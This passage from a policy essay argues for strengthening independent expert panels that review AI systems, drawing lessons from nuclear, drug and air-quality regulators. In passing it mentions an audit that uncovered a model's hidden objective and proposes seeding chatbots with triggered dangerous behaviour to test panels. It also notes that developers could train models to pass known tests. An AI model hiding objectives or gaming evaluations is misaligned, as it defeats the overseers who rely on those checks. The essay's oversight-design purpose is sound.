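The FDA's declining use of panels is the best argument for mandatory referral. The NRC could not cut back in the same way, because the law required a committee to review every reactor application.

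Critics think this wastes experts' time. In her office's *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (2026), Congresswoman Diana Harshbarger complained that top experts were duplicating the NRC's own reviews. She has a point about routine applications. The NRC has issued six early permits for reactor sites since 2000, and the committee recommended a change in only one case, where it wanted a closer look at the danger from explosions on the Mississippi River. But the committee's reviews were not a major cause of delay. Bowen and colleagues estimate that they took about 3 to 11 percent of total licensing time.

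A law could require that a model be referred to the panel when it gains a specified dangerous ability or is put to a new use, such as treating children. The panel could then decline cases that raised nothing new. Requiring the panel to review every AI update would be impractical. If six companies each released one important update a month, it would have to review 72 a year, more than three times the number of reports the reactor committee wrote in 2023.

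A panel that can set its own questions can report a problem the agency did not ask about. In 1966 the reactor committee observed that the industry had paid too little attention to emergency planning, and the regulator eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans. The EU's AI panel can start work on an alert on its own initiative, but a majority of all its members must agree to send it. FDA panels have less freedom, because agency staff write their questions.

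### Access, staff and independent tests

The main evidence for giving panels internal access is the small blind audit in which only the teams with that access found the model's hidden objective. Meta's incomplete answer to its Oversight Board about cross-check is further evidence. Limiting access to a few trained staff, under confidentiality rules, would reduce the security risk. The panel should still be free to publish its conclusions and to say when missing evidence affected them.

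Members who have other jobs can't make much use of a model's files without staff. About 73 percent of the reactor committee's spending in 2023 went to staff and 15 percent to its members. But those staff are NRC employees, so the President's order to cut the committee's personnel could weaken it without removing any members. A separate budget set by the legislature would better protect a panel.

Staff who can run their own tests are even more useful, because a developer may not know the answers to a panel's questions. An outside laboratory could keep a set of test conversations secret and give the results to the panel before the company saw them, as in a clinical trial. This would be expensive, and the laboratory would have to keep writing new tests so that developers could not train their models to pass the old ones.

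### Votes, money and job security

Simultaneous voting has some of the best evidence of any feature, thanks to the FDA's 2007 rule change, and it takes almost no effort to adopt. But a yes or no vote doesn't show what conditions a member attaches to it, so members could also write a short explanation before they see the result, including what would change their minds. Written explanations have less evidence behind them, but they would have shown which "yes" votes on Celebrex applied only to short-term use.

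The FDA voting studies support a narrow rule on financial ties more than a total ban, because members who worked only for the sponsor showed the clearest difference in voting. A panel could therefore exclude the sponsor's own advisers and still appoint people with wider industry experience. An AI panel could also hear from company engineers as witnesses without giving them a vote.

The argument for giving members secure terms is based on what officials have done to panels without them. NASA removed members who had criticised it, and the US health secretary replaced an entire vaccine committee in 2025. No experiment has measured how the threat of dismissal changes what members say, but the threat gives them an obvious reason to be cautious.

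Renewable terms similarly give members who want reappointment an incentive to please whoever grants it. The July version of the reactor bill would normally limit members to two four-year terms, but would let the NRC grant more if it found a "compelling need". A single longer term, with dismissal only for misconduct or failure to do the work, would remove that incentive. It would also fit Laux's principle that nobody should hold power indefinitely.

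### Making disagreement count

Publishing dissent is valuable because a fault may be visible to only one member. Suppose each of 11 members independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing a subtle fault. The probability that at least one notices it is 43 percent (1 − 0.95¹¹), but the probability that a majority does is practically zero. A report that contains only the majority's opinion could omit the panel's most important finding. A lone dissenter may also be wrong, so the report should include the reasons for the dissent and the majority's reply. If members fear retaliation, the report could leave out dissenters' names.

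A "comply or explain" rule requires the convening body to follow a panel's advice or publish its reasons for rejecting it. The NRC's replies to the reactor committee work this way. Officials still make the final decision and may have good reasons to disagree, but they cannot ignore the advice without explanation.

A rule that requires a reply to a panel's advice is stronger when a court can enforce it. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to explain any important difference between a proposed air quality standard and the advice of its scientific panel. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although most of the panel wanted 13 or 14. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that the agency had not adequately justified its decision, and the agency lowered the limit to 12 in 2012, six years after its original decision. An AI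 model could be obsolete long before such a case ended, so an AI panel would need a short deadline for the reply, and perhaps a rule that delays the launch until the reply appears.

### Testing the panel itself

None of these features guarantees that a panel can detect faults. A convening body could test this by planting faults in some of the panel's cases, as researchers did with the AI auditors. It might remove a group of patients from a model's training data, train a chatbot to give dangerous advice under rare conditions, or leave a failed test out of a briefing. The panel would know that some cases contained planted faults, but not which ones.

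In a 2008 experiment led by Sara Schroter of the BMJ, researchers inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to about 600 expert reviewers for medical journals. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three in the first paper, and training made little difference. They worked alone, and a group that pooled its findings would probably have caught more.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain. If a panel finds 6 of 10 planted faults, its detection rate is about 60 percent. If it also finds 12 real faults, the system probably had about 20, and about 8 of them remain. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

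The results would also be imprecise, since a panel that found 8 of 10 planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The tests would take members' time, and someone would have to make sure no faulty system reached the public. Still, even a rough measurement would be an improvement, because most convening bodies now judge a panel's competence by its members' qualifications.

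### The auditors that six companies must hire

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

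The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

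The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to check. No audit has to finish by a set date. The published commitments do not specify whether auditors can examine model weights, training data or failed tests, or whether they can publish what they find. A company could meet the 31 December deadline whether it gives its auditor the kind of access METR had at Anthropic or a set of prepared documents.

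Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending its client. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but they must follow legal standards and can lose their licences. The accord would be stronger if a public body approved the auditors, set their minimum access and received their reports directly.

### When a stronger panel gives false reassurance

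Some critics would object that strengthening panels could make matters worse. A panel with famous members, legal status and published reports is more reassuring than a weak one, but may still be unable to understand the system. Companies might then test less carefully, and the public might trust a product because experts had approved it. Green made a similar argument about the people who supervise government algorithms.

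The objection holds in some conditions. Suppose 10 of every 100 new AI systems have a serious fault, and a panel catches 6 of the 10 without rejecting any sound systems. It approves 94, of which 4 are faulty, so the risk from an approved system falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent. But if companies relax because they expect the panel to catch their mistakes, 25 of the 100 systems might be faulty. At the same catch rate, the panel would catch 15 and approve 85, of which 10 would be faulty. The risk would be about 12 percent, higher than the 10 percent without a panel.

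A panel that caught 90 percent of faults would reduce the risk to about 3 percent even if companies had relaxed that much. The danger therefore comes mainly from giving a panel more prestige without improving its ability to detect faults. Nobody has measured how much AI companies relax when outsiders review their work.

A panel can limit the danger by publishing its results on planted faults, listing what it did not examine, and leaving legal responsibility with the company. It can also treat approval as provisional. In 2025 the reactor committee found that a plan to restart the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan was sound, but said it would monitor the restart and early operation to check that its findings remained valid. An AI panel has more reason to treat approval this way, because the developer may change the system soon after the panel approves it.
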